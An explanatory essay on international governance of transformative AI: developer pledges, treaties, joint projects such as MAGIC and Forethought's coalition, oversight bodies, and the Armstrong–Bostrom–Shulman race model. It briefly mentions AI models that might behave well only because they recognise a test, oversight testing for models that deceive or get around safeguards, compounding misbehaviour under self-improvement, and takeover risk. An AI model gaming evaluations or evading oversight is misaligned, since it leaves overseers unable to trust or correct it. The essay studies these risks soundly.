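# Whether AI developers can be trusted to pursue international, carefully overseen development of transformative AI without a binding agreement

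## What is being proposed, and what would developers be trusted to do?

Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. There is no agreed test for when AI meets this definition, but some of the people building it expect it to do so soon. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put the likely effect at perhaps ten times that of the industrial revolution, at ten times the speed. Two related terms are "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means a system with all the cognitive abilities of a person, and "superintelligence", which means systems well beyond that. Transformative AI is the looser term, since a system could upend an economy without matching people at everything.

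A frontier developer is a company training the most capable AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These companies change over time, so people who draft rules tend to define the term by a measurement. Hassabis would count any organisation whose model reaches certain scores on a regularly updated set of tests. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would apply his rules to any model above a threshold of computing power.

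The worry about haste centres on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does much of the work of building the next, more capable AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserved the phrase for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and said the company had not reached that point. But by May its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent in early 2025, and human review had become a bottleneck. Anthropic warned that if models build their successors, the occasional misbehaviour of today's models could compound from one generation to the next while people understand less and less of it. One Google DeepMind researcher, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, pointed out that testers can establish whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will continue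 to when it matters. More time would let safety research catch up and governments prepare, but how much it would help is guesswork. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) gave an example in which the chance that AI irreversibly takes over is 75% at full speed and about 40% under well-run American regulation. The project's forecasters offered these figures as an illustration and called themselves highly uncertain.

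Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, without halting development entirely, so that safety work can keep up. The term spread in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to make pacing possible. Fortune (2026) reported that they did not ask any company to slow down at the time.

### From a shared project to a shared referee

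Many people have proposed building the most advanced AI cooperatively, across borders, and having outsiders check it before each major step, such as a very large training run, the use of a new model in the developer's own research, or a public release. This proposal combines a joint project with an oversight body, though either could exist without the other. A joint project is a single organisation, backed by several states, that develops advanced AI itself. An oversight body sets rules for developers or inspects them, but doesn't build AI. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* keeps the two separate. The distinction matters because a joint project takes over the work that companies now do, or hires them to do it, while an oversight body leaves them competing under supervision.

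The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an influential case for collaboration in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 28*, part of a reading-group guide to the book, summarises his argument, in which several projects are close to building very powerful AI and the first to succeed will gain a great deal. Each team's performance depends on its ability and luck, minus a penalty for its safety precautions. A team that takes more care is more likely to lose, so every team has a reason to take less, even if all of them would prefer everybody to be careful. Bostrom called this a race dynamic. Collaboration would remove the reason to hurry. He expected it to make progress safer and slower, which would leave more time to respond. He also expected less damage from the contest itself, freer sharing of safety ideas and a fairer spread of the gains.

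The guide adds that precautions also benefit the developer that takes them, because the winner has to live with the consequences of its own safety choices. A team that takes no precautions may win and gain nothing of value. If precautions had no benefit to the developer, nobody would take any, even without competition. In the model, developers therefore take fewer precautions than everyone would want, but in many versions they still take some. The dispute is over whether the care a developer takes out of self-interest is enough.

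Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, raised other doubts at the time. He suggested that customers might reward careful companies, and that AI that works closely with people might have to be safe to be useful, so safety and capability would advance together. He also argued that a secretive international project makes less sense if progress is slow and incremental. His last point has held up fairly well. Anthropic's 2026 account also describes most progress as incremental, with developers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. His hope that good incentives might soften the race looks weaker, since Hassabis described the industry in July 2026 as being in an extremely intense commercial and geopolitical race, with progress moving faster than understanding.

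Bostrom also thought that agreeing to share is easiest when nobody knows who will come out ahead, but that few people at that stage think the subject important enough to negotiate over. In the meantime, he suggested that people promote a "common good principle", that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Such a principle is a pledge, and OpenAI later wrote one in a similar spirit into its Charter. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) explores a different route, in which ordinary corporations develop AI, with shareholders from many countries and within a framework of government rules. He called this model basically the status quo, and said he was offering it for comparison with other options and did not hold it with very high conviction.

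The idea of international control entered company policy in May 2023 with OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then three of the company's leaders. They suggested that the leading efforts could be coordinated either through a project set up by major governments, which many existing efforts would join, or through an agreement among developers to limit the growth of AI capability to a certain rate per year. They also thought the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Above some threshold of capability or computing power, this authority could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely a developer deployed them. Voluntary restraint would come first and later be replaced by something firmer. Companies would begin by voluntarily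 adopting parts of what the agency might one day require, and individual countries would then put those parts into practice. They ruled out simply stopping development, arguing that because the benefits were so large and the cost of building was falling, a ban would need something like global surveillance and might fail even then.

OpenAI returned to the subject in November 2025, when its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down as recursive self-improvement came closer. By the middle of 2026, the heads of all three leading companies had published plans. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared the plans and found wide agreement. All three heads wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, and a body that could limit access to the dangerous ones. They also wanted the United States to set the terms.

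They differed over who should oversee developers. Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power to block a release, like the Federal Aviation Administration's power over aircraft. Hassabis preferred an industry-funded body under federal supervision, modelled on the one that polices American stockbrokers. Developers would at first hand over their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Passing the tests would later become a condition of selling in the US market, and the body could coordinate a slowdown if things became serious enough. Altman turned to international oversight sooner. In a Financial Times article reported by SiliconANGLE (2026), he proposed a US-led international forum that would set standards and share the technology with countries and companies that follow the rules. A month earlier, he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written in *Built for broad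 benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) that an international organisation should make it possible for the world to slow frontier development when needed. By 30 November, OpenAI was also calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*.

These plans are narrower than the ideas of 2014 and 2023. None of the three men proposed a joint project. Companies would keep building AI, and someone else would check it. Amodei wanted to start with a coalition of democracies that would share advanced chips among its members, deny them to adversaries, and bring in the rest of the world over time. In both his plan and Hassabis's, the main check comes at release. That is late if the danger lies in AI that builds AI, because a developer can use a new model for its own research before releasing it. Amodei did want testers to look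 for the ability to automate research, but the sanction he described applies to deployment.

No treaty requires developers to follow the proposal, so for now it depends on what they do voluntarily. They would have to delay a training run when the safety work is not ready, give outside testers a model and wait for the results, including unwelcome ones, and report truthfully how much computing power they are using and for what.

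### Pledge, contract, national law and treaty

Developers' promises vary in how binding they are. The weakest is the pledge, or voluntary commitment, which is a public promise that no law or contract enforces. It gives critics, customers and employees a standard to hold the company to. A pledge is quick to make and quick to change, and Amodei counts the ease of change as a merit. He learned from Anthropic's own safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards, that a rigid list written in advance tends to lead to effort being spent on requirements that turn out to matter little. A company can revise such a list, and he noted that revising a statute is much harder. He is probably right about that, but the same freedom to correct mistakes also lets a developer drop a promise because it has become inconvenient.

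If developers sign a contract to delay, either with each other or with an auditor, the injured party can go to court when it is broken. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers stop work when a model shows dangerous capabilities, and some versions of its scheme involve such a contract while others do not. In the loosest version, only public pressure holds a developer to its pause. In another, the developers agree among themselves on the conditions for pausing. In a tighter version, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, all of whom pause if any one model fails. In September 2026, the lead legislators behind three American state laws on AI safety urged the companies to set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing, in a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026). Whether such an agreement would count as a contract depends on its wording. Even a well-drafted contract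 binds only the companies that sign it, and they can release one another from it.

National law applies even to companies that have promised nothing, and it lets a public authority punish them or forbid what they plan to do. Two company proposals from the same month differ on this power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observed that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot block a deployment, whereas under Anthropic's plan the government can block or reverse one that fails its tests. Both plans provide for outside scrutiny, but under OpenAI's a developer could ignore findings it dislikes. The main weakness of national law is its limited reach abroad. Hassabis's rules could cover any frontier model sold in the United States, wherever its maker is based, but not a model that a foreign laboratory builds for use in its own country.

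A treaty, the usual form of binding agreement, creates duties between states under international law and applies to companies through their governments. In Forethought's plain-English draft treaty, member countries agree that nobody will train a model using more than 10^27 computing operations without approval from a new international organisation. This limit would normally bind an American or Japanese company through its own country's law. The treaty would add an obligation on the other country's government to restrain its companies too. No world police force would enforce the treaty, and a state can withdraw or cheat.

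A voluntary commitment can be stricter than a legally binding one. For example, a sincere pledge to stop training would restrict a developer more than a treaty that only requires governments to exchange information.

### Three parts of trust

A developer might announce in January that it will delay its next large training run until July so that outside researchers can finish studying its current model. Whether a developer can be trusted to hold back in this way depends on whether it intends to, whether it can do so while its rivals continue, and whether anyone can tell if it has.

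The company may not mean it. Perhaps the new data centre was never going to be ready before July, so the company gives up nothing by making the announcement. Or perhaps the managers will start the run in March under another name. Suspicion of this kind is common. When Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the world should have the option of slowing down, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think it was a genuine call to slow down (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Outsiders cannot observe a company's intentions directly, so they have to judge them by what the company has done before and what it stands to lose.

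Now suppose the company is sincere. In April a rival releases a better model and customers begin to leave, so in May the company regretfully starts its run. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the employees who signed the July 2026 statement thought no single company could risk slowing down alone. In an economic model in *Racing to Ruin*, a firm carries on whatever its rival does when the risk is low relative to the profit from advancing. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. In that second situation, even a sincere company needs a reason to believe that its rival will wait too.

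Or suppose that the company means it, can sustain the pause, and waits until July as promised. Its rivals cannot see into its data centres, so they assume that it is training in secret and start their own runs. If the promise was meant to let everyone slow down together, it has failed even though the company kept it. Anthropic wrote that cheating is much harder to detect with AI than with other technologies that states have brought under arms control. Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and a developer that secretly continues while others pause could take the lead.

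A national law with heavy penalties would give developers who only weakly intend to wait a stronger reason to do so, and it would reduce the disadvantage of waiting by restraining their domestic competitors. It would still need inspectors, or some technical means of checking, to establish what developers were running in their data centres.

Anthropic's offer in the June essay leaves all three questions open. The company said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, and if there were systems for confirming that developers around the world had really slowed down. "Expected" is weaker than a promise, the decision would depend partly on Anthropic's rivals, and the systems did not yet exist.

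## What forms could international development and oversight take?

Proposals for international AI institutions range from a single laboratory with a worldwide monopoly to a testing body that looks at models a month before release. Their designers all have to decide who belongs, how members vote, whether rivals may keep building, who holds the finished models, who pays, who benefits, and whether anything could start before governments sign a treaty.

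### Joint projects

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed the most centralised design. MAGIC would be one highly secure facility, and no other organisation could legally train AI above a set amount of computing power. They reasoned that a system might become dangerous during training, so auditing it afterwards would be too late. Somebody would have to watch the training and be able to abort it, which is easier in one place than in many. Member countries would order cloud-computing companies to refuse large training runs for anyone else. They would also track advanced chips and deny them to countries that stayed outside. Development of narrow AI, such as software that reads medical scans, could continue as before.

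MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as those already in use and look for designs it could prove safe. It would not build stronger models until it had found one. If the requirement for proof is taken literally, this might take a very long time, since nobody knows how to prove that a large language model is safe. The proposal also dates from the GPT-4 era. Companies have since released much stronger models, and a ban on new training runs would leave those in use.

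The draft treaty with the 10^27 limit is part of a design that gives the United States far more control. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the founders would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. They would invest in a new organisation, which would hire one or more existing developers, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build AGI. The organisation would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. This would bring AGI sooner, which Forethought accepts so that the project can gain a large enough lead to stop for a few months at the most dangerous points.

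The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wants to support European industry as well as safety. Its report *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a public institution that would build trustworthy general-purpose AI and help Europe catch up. The estimated cost, taken from the centre's earlier report *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues), is €30–35 billion over three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. Petropoulos and colleagues reply that the richest developer does not always win, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had done well with comparatively little. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) makes a related case for a partnership of "bridge powers", countries that could become trusted suppliers because of their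 data protection and rule of law.

| | MAGIC | Forethought's coalition | European "CERN for AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Open to all countries, perhaps with the US and China in the lead | The US and eight allies; others, including China, may buy in | EU and neighbouring states, the UK, Switzerland and Canada |
| Votes | No rule proposed | By shareholding, with 52% for the US | Partly by investment, with a supermajority for major decisions |
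| Rival developers | Banned above a computing threshold | Members need approval; outsiders who build lose AI trade | Free to continue |
| Who holds the models | The central facility | The founders, each with part of an encrypted model | The institution, which releases or licenses the less dangerous ones |
| Who pays | Member states | Governments and companies, as investors | The EU, governments and companies |
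| Benefits | Shared among all members | Profits by investment, with a portion for cooperative outsiders | Open models and licences, mainly to help European firms |
| Start without a new treaty? | In part, through national bans | No | Yes, under existing EU law |

MAGIC's missing voting rule is a serious gap in a plan for a worldwide monopoly. Forethought's proposal includes one, and most of its protection against an American takeover depends on that rule. The US would hold 52% of the shares, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries that refrain from frontier training 10%. The remaining 23% would be for sale. Ordinary business needs a simple majority, so the US could decide it alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy can run), need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement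 of two-thirds of the founders. Six of the nine founders would have to agree, so any four could block the US.

Without the founders' veto, American officials might be able to take even the major decisions by themselves. Companies may buy shares but cannot vote. If they bought the whole 23% and their shares dropped out of the count, the US would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, just over two-thirds. Forethought's draft treaty text requires only two-thirds of the votes and leaves out the veto.

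Physical safeguards would back up the votes. The data centres would be in several member countries, with half of the capacity in the US, and every founder's leaders would have a switch to shut them down. The project would also encrypt each model and split the key among the founders, for which Forethought suggests Shamir's secret sharing. With nine founders, the key could be the value at zero of a polynomial of degree five, and each founder would receive a different point on the curve. Any six founders could combine their points to work out the polynomial and therefore the key, while five would learn nothing about it. This would stop one country from taking an encrypted model and using it alone, but it would offer much less protection once the project has decrypted the model to run it. Forethought concedes that the US might not accept the shutdown switches either, and offers a milder version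 in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

Joining would let the US share the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. Its allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, or to supply China instead. Forethought admits that such threats look unlikely today, but argues that governments would behave differently if they thought superintelligence was close. A more persuasive reason for the US to join is that it would give up little under the plan, since it would keep control of nearly all everyday decisions.

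Forethought compared this project with three alternatives. A project run by the US government alone would make decisions faster and be easier to keep secret, but it would have fewer safeguards against an American dictatorship and be less likely to share its gains. A project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but it would be harder to set up, would require more concessions to authoritarian governments, and might stall in the Security Council. Private companies under regulation would innovate more and spread power more widely, but they would keep racing. Forethought tentatively preferred the coalition. In a footnote, the author reported becoming more hesitant since first writing the note, because it now seemed more likely that AI's self-improvement will be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI safe. If both are true,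 regulated companies look better, because there is less need for a long lead at a dangerous moment.

### CERN and Intelsat as precedents

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954 as a particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Each member has one vote on CERN's council and contributes according to national income. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. Petropoulos and colleagues noted that members commit their money for at least seven years. Other countries can take part as associates or observers.

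CERN is a sound comparison for funding, because a frontier training run, like a particle accelerator, costs more than most countries would pay alone. CERN also shows that governments can fund a laboratory for decades and leave the science to scientists. But it had no private companies ahead of it, sold no product that could upend an economy, and never needed to stop anyone else from doing physics. It also has a duty to publish, which would be reckless for an AI that could help someone make a biological weapon. Petropoulos and colleagues borrowed less from CERN than their title suggests. Their research structure comes mainly from the American defence research agency DARPA, which gives programme directors unusual freedom. They rejected CERN's legal form because a new intergovernmental organisation would take too long to negotiate. They prefer a Joint Undertaking, a partnership that the EU can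 create under its existing treaties. The European supercomputing venture EuroHPC used this form and was running ten months after it was proposed.

CERN fits better as a model for safety research, where researchers can publish much of what they find. Chatham House has argued for a "CERN for AI" of this kind, saying that no single global institution exists to promote or research safer AI. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, compared present AI development to a world in which builders can't or won't team up, so one person makes each building without the time or expertise to do it well. He thought a CERN for AI deserved serious consideration but was not sure it was the right overall plan. Hassabis has long favoured something similar. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every other major company agreed to one. He answered "I think so" and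 said he had always hoped developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI came near (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026).

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues for a different precedent, because people will probably use AGI mainly for business. Intelsat was the international organisation that built and owned the first global system of communications satellites. A small group of countries founded it in 1964 under an interim agreement. Votes were based on investment, and the American company Comsat held about 61% of them and managed the system. A permanent agreement reduced American control from 1973, and the organisation became a private company in 2001. Forethought regards Intelsat as proof that several countries can build a commercially and strategically important technology together, and that the US and its allies both gained more than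 they would have if the US had built the system alone.

The proposed AGI project closely follows Intelsat in its voting rules and in its plan to begin with an interim arrangement and negotiate a permanent one later. Intelsat is a weaker precedent for dealing with rivals. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat for most of its history and set up a competing network, Intersputnik. This did Intelsat's members little harm, since a second satellite network is mostly a nuisance to the first. A second AGI project outside the agreement would take away the extra time for careful development that the first was supposed to provide. AGI is also easier to steal than a satellite, because a spy could copy it onto a hard drive.

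### Oversight bodies

An oversight body leaves development to existing developers. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by a group that included researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, described four possible institutions, only one of which would fully oversee developers.

The Advanced AI Governance Organization described by Ho and colleagues would set standards, help countries put them into law, and possibly monitor whether they had done so. Monitoring could range from self-reporting by countries, as under the Paris climate agreement, to audits of their regulators, as in aviation, to inspections of large data centres, similar to the IAEA's inspections of nuclear sites. Ho and colleagues expected agreement to get harder as monitoring became more intrusive. They also worried that international standards take a long time to write, while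 frontier models become outdated and widely available within about a year. To get countries to join, members might share AI or computing power only with participants.

The Commission on Frontier AI described by Ho and colleagues would assess the evidence, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and leave decisions to governments. They thought this worthwhile in most circumstances, but research on the risks of advanced AI was still thin, whereas the climate panel's latest assessment drew on 14,000 papers. A Frontier AI Collaborative, modeled on the vaccine alliance Gavi, would buy or develop AI and supply it to countries that the market serves badly. It could also offer access as a reward for accepting safety rules, though providing access might spread dangerous technology. An AI Safety Project would gather leading researchers and give them computing power and access to companies'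 models. But the companies might refuse that access, and the project might draw safety researchers away from the organizations building the AI.

Joel Christoph (2024) went much further towards a world regulator. *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* proposed a UN body, created by treaty, that would ban unauthorised AGI development, license the rest and coordinate a shared research programme. It would combine the ban typical of a joint project with the inspectors of an oversight body. Countries with advanced AI would start with 100 votes each, a middle tier with 50 and the remainder with 25, with extra votes for technological contribution or population. Companies and civil society groups would share 200 votes. Critical decisions would need a two-thirds majority, and no bloc could cast more than 40% of the total vote. Member states would fund 70%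 of the core budget, and private partners and investment income would cover the rest. A separate fund would help poorer countries share in the benefits.

Some of Christoph's numbers are hard to defend. He sets the threshold for AGI training at 1,000 petaflop-days, or about 9 × 10^22 operations. That is roughly a ten-thousandth of the limit in Forethought's draft treaty and less than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, so IAIGO would be licensing many ordinary models. To gain approval, a system would have to respect its ethical constraints in more than 99.99% of 10,000 test scenarios, which means it could not fail even once. It would also have to give understandable explanations for 95% of its decisions. Nobody has tests that could reliably establish either, and a model might behave well only because it recognised the test. Christoph expected IAIGO to take five to seven years to become fully operational.

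Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed certifying countries instead of companies. An International AI Organization would check whether each country's rules and enforcement met an international standard. Members could then ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries. The idea comes from aviation and shipping, as GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* explains. If a country's air safety authority falls short, other countries may bar its airlines from landing, which gives it a reason to fix the problem even if no inspector can order it to. International officials would not have to examine every model, and governments would keep control of their own companies. But customs officers would have trouble telling which AI went into a product. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a government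 could pass the audit and still build superintelligence for its army.

Whether an oversight body needs a treaty depends mostly on who founds it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) explains that an intergovernmental organisation is created by an international agreement, while a non-governmental one has private members and operates under national law. IAIGO is intergovernmental. The standards body that Hassabis proposed in July 2026 would begin as an American institution, so it could start much sooner than IAIGO. He hoped that other countries would later agree on shared standards, and he told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

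Most of the body's board would be independent, and its members would include Turing Award winners, other experts, and representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Industry would pay for expert staff and the large amount of computing power that testing needs. The body would test models for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and for signs that they deceive people or try to get around their safeguards. Developers would help write the tests at first, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It would replace outdated tests perhaps every three months. The rules could cover any frontier model, whether or not its weights were public, but models below the frontier would be exempt, whoever made them. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) reported that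 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, soon backed the idea.

Hassabis was less specific about slowing down. He did not say in his text who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, or what would happen to a company that refused to join.

A few weeks earlier, AI executives at a G7 meeting had asked governments to share some oversight responsibilities with companies through a common standards framework. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argued that governments should accept only if they and civil society helped write the standards and the standards were enforceable. At the most restrictive end of the range, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposed a treaty to halt dangerous development until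 it can proceed safely.

### One training run under each arrangement

Suppose a company wants to train a model using 3 × 10^27 operations, three times the limit in Forethought's draft treaty. A month into training, tests will show that the model can do much of an AI researcher's work.

In the joint project, the company is a contractor. The member governments chose it by a two-thirds vote and held another two-thirds vote to adopt a policy on which test results require a halt. Forethought's list of major decisions does not include starting a particular run, so the US can approve this one with its own votes. Training begins in data centres across the member countries. When a test produces the worrying result, the policy requires the company to stop. No other company in a member country may train a comparable model without permission, so the contractor can wait without losing customers to a domestic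 rival. If American officials order it to restart early, another founder can use its shutdown switch, assuming the US ever agreed to the switches. After some months of safety work, training resumes and finishes. Six founders supply their parts of the key, and the members vote on deployment. Investors then receive a share of the profits.

Under IAIGO, the company owns the model and pays for the training. It first submits a plan describing how the model might fail and how the company would halt the work, which the scientific board and the ethics commission must both approve. Automated systems report the computing power in use, and inspectors visit at least every three months if they class the site as high-risk. If the model produces an alarming result, the company stops, but a rival whose own model has produced none carries on. Each week of waiting therefore hurts the company, which gives its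 managers a motive to argue that the result was a fluke. The finished model spends at least three months under observation before the company may sell it.

Hassabis's standards body would do nothing at the one-month point, so the company would decide for itself whether to stop and could use the finished model to help develop its successor. Testers would see the model up to 30 days before its public release, though in the early, voluntary phase the company could decline to send it. Under the certification scheme, international officials would check whether the company's government had competent regulators and leave oversight of the model to those regulators, so the officials might never see it themselves.

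The joint project would remove most of a developer's temptation to hurry, and IAIGO would remove some of it. The standards body would catch certain dangerous products but leave the race to build them mostly unchanged.

### The dispute over centralising development

A project that built AGI first, with every competitor banned, would give whoever controlled it more power than any company has now. Forethought lists this among its main hesitations. It replies that members of a coalition will demand checks because each fears the others, and that the AI's basic rules should prevent it from being loyal to any one country or person. How reassuring this is depends on what would happen without the project. If one company is going to pull far ahead anyway, nine governments with vetoes are probably a better check on the project than a board is on that company. But if several companies would stay roughly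 level, the project would concentrate power that would otherwise stay divided. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a project directly controlled by a single government and warns that, without enough caution and security, it could damage national security more than the status quo does.

People who have worked with international organisations may worry more about incompetence. EuroHPC, the model for the European plan, recruited only 21 more people in 2023 and ended the year with 36 staff. It blamed a shortage of administrators and difficulty finding specialists. Petropoulos and colleagues would pay competitive salaries and limit governments to strategic decisions, as the European Space Agency does. That might fix the hiring problem. A monopoly is meant to cause some delay, so slowness matters less there, but it becomes a serious problem if a competitor outside the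 agreement is catching up. Forethought also fears that a badly run project could lose control of its AI by mistake, which a monopoly would not prevent.

Hausenloy and colleagues would cut MAGIC's sensitive systems off from the internet, limit what each scientist knows and threaten leakers with prison. They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large project can stay secret. But the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the project's bomb designs to the Soviet Union. More member countries would mean more people with access and more governments with reasons to spy. MAGIC should be compared, though, with several private companies, each holding its own frontier model, and Forethought thinks government involvement would probably improve on their security. One well-guarded site might leak less often than five ordinary ones, though a leak would matter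 more.

Hausenloy and colleagues accept part of the complaint about lost innovation. They say that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than a single facility, and they offer a compromise of fewer than ten networked laboratories, with some loss of security. Forethought's proposed project could involve more than one company, which would keep some of the variety. Neither design would restrict ordinary uses of AI, but both would give up competition at the frontier, where a rival sometimes finds a flaw or a better method that the leader missed. Anyone who thinks the frontier is moving too fast will count part of that loss as a benefit, so the disagreement is partly about how dangerous AI is.

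China would be harder to include. Hausenloy and colleagues imagined the US and China championing MAGIC together, but did not discuss whether this was politically feasible. Forethought leaves China out of the founding group because it presumes that the US would refuse to include it, and leaves Taiwan out to make it easier for China to join later. China could buy shares, and would get cheap access to the project's AI if it stopped frontier training. But even if it bought all 23% of the shares on offer, it could not block a major decision. Chinese leaders would be giving up their own frontier AI for a minority stake in an American-controlled project. They might well prefer to race, a risk Forethought acknowledges. Ho and colleagues noted that a club of like-minded countries makes decisions more quickly, but may find it harder to bring others in later. China would have to give up less under an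 oversight body such as IAIGO or under the certification scheme, because it could keep its own developers, although it would still have to admit inspectors or auditors.

Some supporters of inspection object to a CERN for AI. They argue that governments would probably fund a new public laboratory that spends years trying to catch up with the leading companies, while those companies carry on as before. They think merging the companies into one project and pausing all other development would make a real difference to safety, but is unlikely to happen. In their view, the world has too little enforcement and political will, and a new laboratory would not provide more of either. They want governments to agree on what no developer may do, and then set up inspectors to check compliance.

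This criticism of the European plan is largely right about haste. A laboratory that leaves its rivals free to continue gives them no reason to wait, and a public competitor might even add to the pressure. The laboratory could still be useful to inspectors, who need staff who have trained large models and computing power that does not belong to the companies they inspect. It could supply both, although it would be recruiting from the same small pool of experts. The objection also does not apply to every joint project. MAGIC and Forethought's coalition both depend on a ban that somebody has to enforce, so their supporters need inspection as much as their critics do.

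## What does competition push developers to do?

If nobody enforces a ban, each developer decides for itself how careful to be, while competing for customers, researchers and money. A company whose managers sincerely want to go slowly may still hurry. They may believe that somebody will build the technology whatever they do. Martin sees this fatalism across the industry (*Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*). If the managers are right, slowing down only changes who builds it first, and they would rather it was them. They may also expect a company that falls behind to lose the income and staff that its safety research depends on. Whether this reasoning is right depends on how rivals would respond, which economists and philosophers have tried to model.

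### A race in which the fastest wins

A year before Bostrom's book came out, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put the race dynamic, in which teams give up safety for speed, into mathematics. The model uses five quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ.
- s is the safety level that a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
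- μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which is a great help if capabilities run from 0 to 1 and very little if they run from 0 to 10.
- e is the enmity between teams. At 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds. At 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it.

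Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all of them choose the same s. Each then wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team, and a win by an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), which is se less, so the team gains εse/μ from the cut. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, so it loses ε/n. Teams keep cutting as long as the gain is larger than the loss, so they stop when se/μ = 1/n. This gives s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1.

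With two bitter rivals (e = 1) and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, the chance of disaster is 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 1/4. If both teams took every precaution, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would rise to 1/2. Neither team can achieve this by taking full precautions alone, because it would usually lose to a less careful rival.

Extra teams make this worse. With five teams, the safety level falls to one fifth. Each team gains as much as before by skimping on safety, but it is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

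Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
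| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity improves safety in every column, which is an argument for merging teams into joint projects or at least getting them to agree on common aims. More surprisingly, teams are safest when they don't know their own or each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak will take risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will take risks to stay ahead. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, e, so a leader with a narrow lead takes few precautions.

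Adding teams raises the risk, with one exception. When teams know only their own capability, and capability matters a great deal, adding teams lowers the risk because the winner among many teams is probably very capable and has no need to take risks. At μ = 10 and e = 1, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 1.3% to 0.5%.

These percentages illustrate the direction of each effect and are not forecasts. The teams also choose only once and can't watch each other, respond, or build a reputation, all of which could make a race safer.

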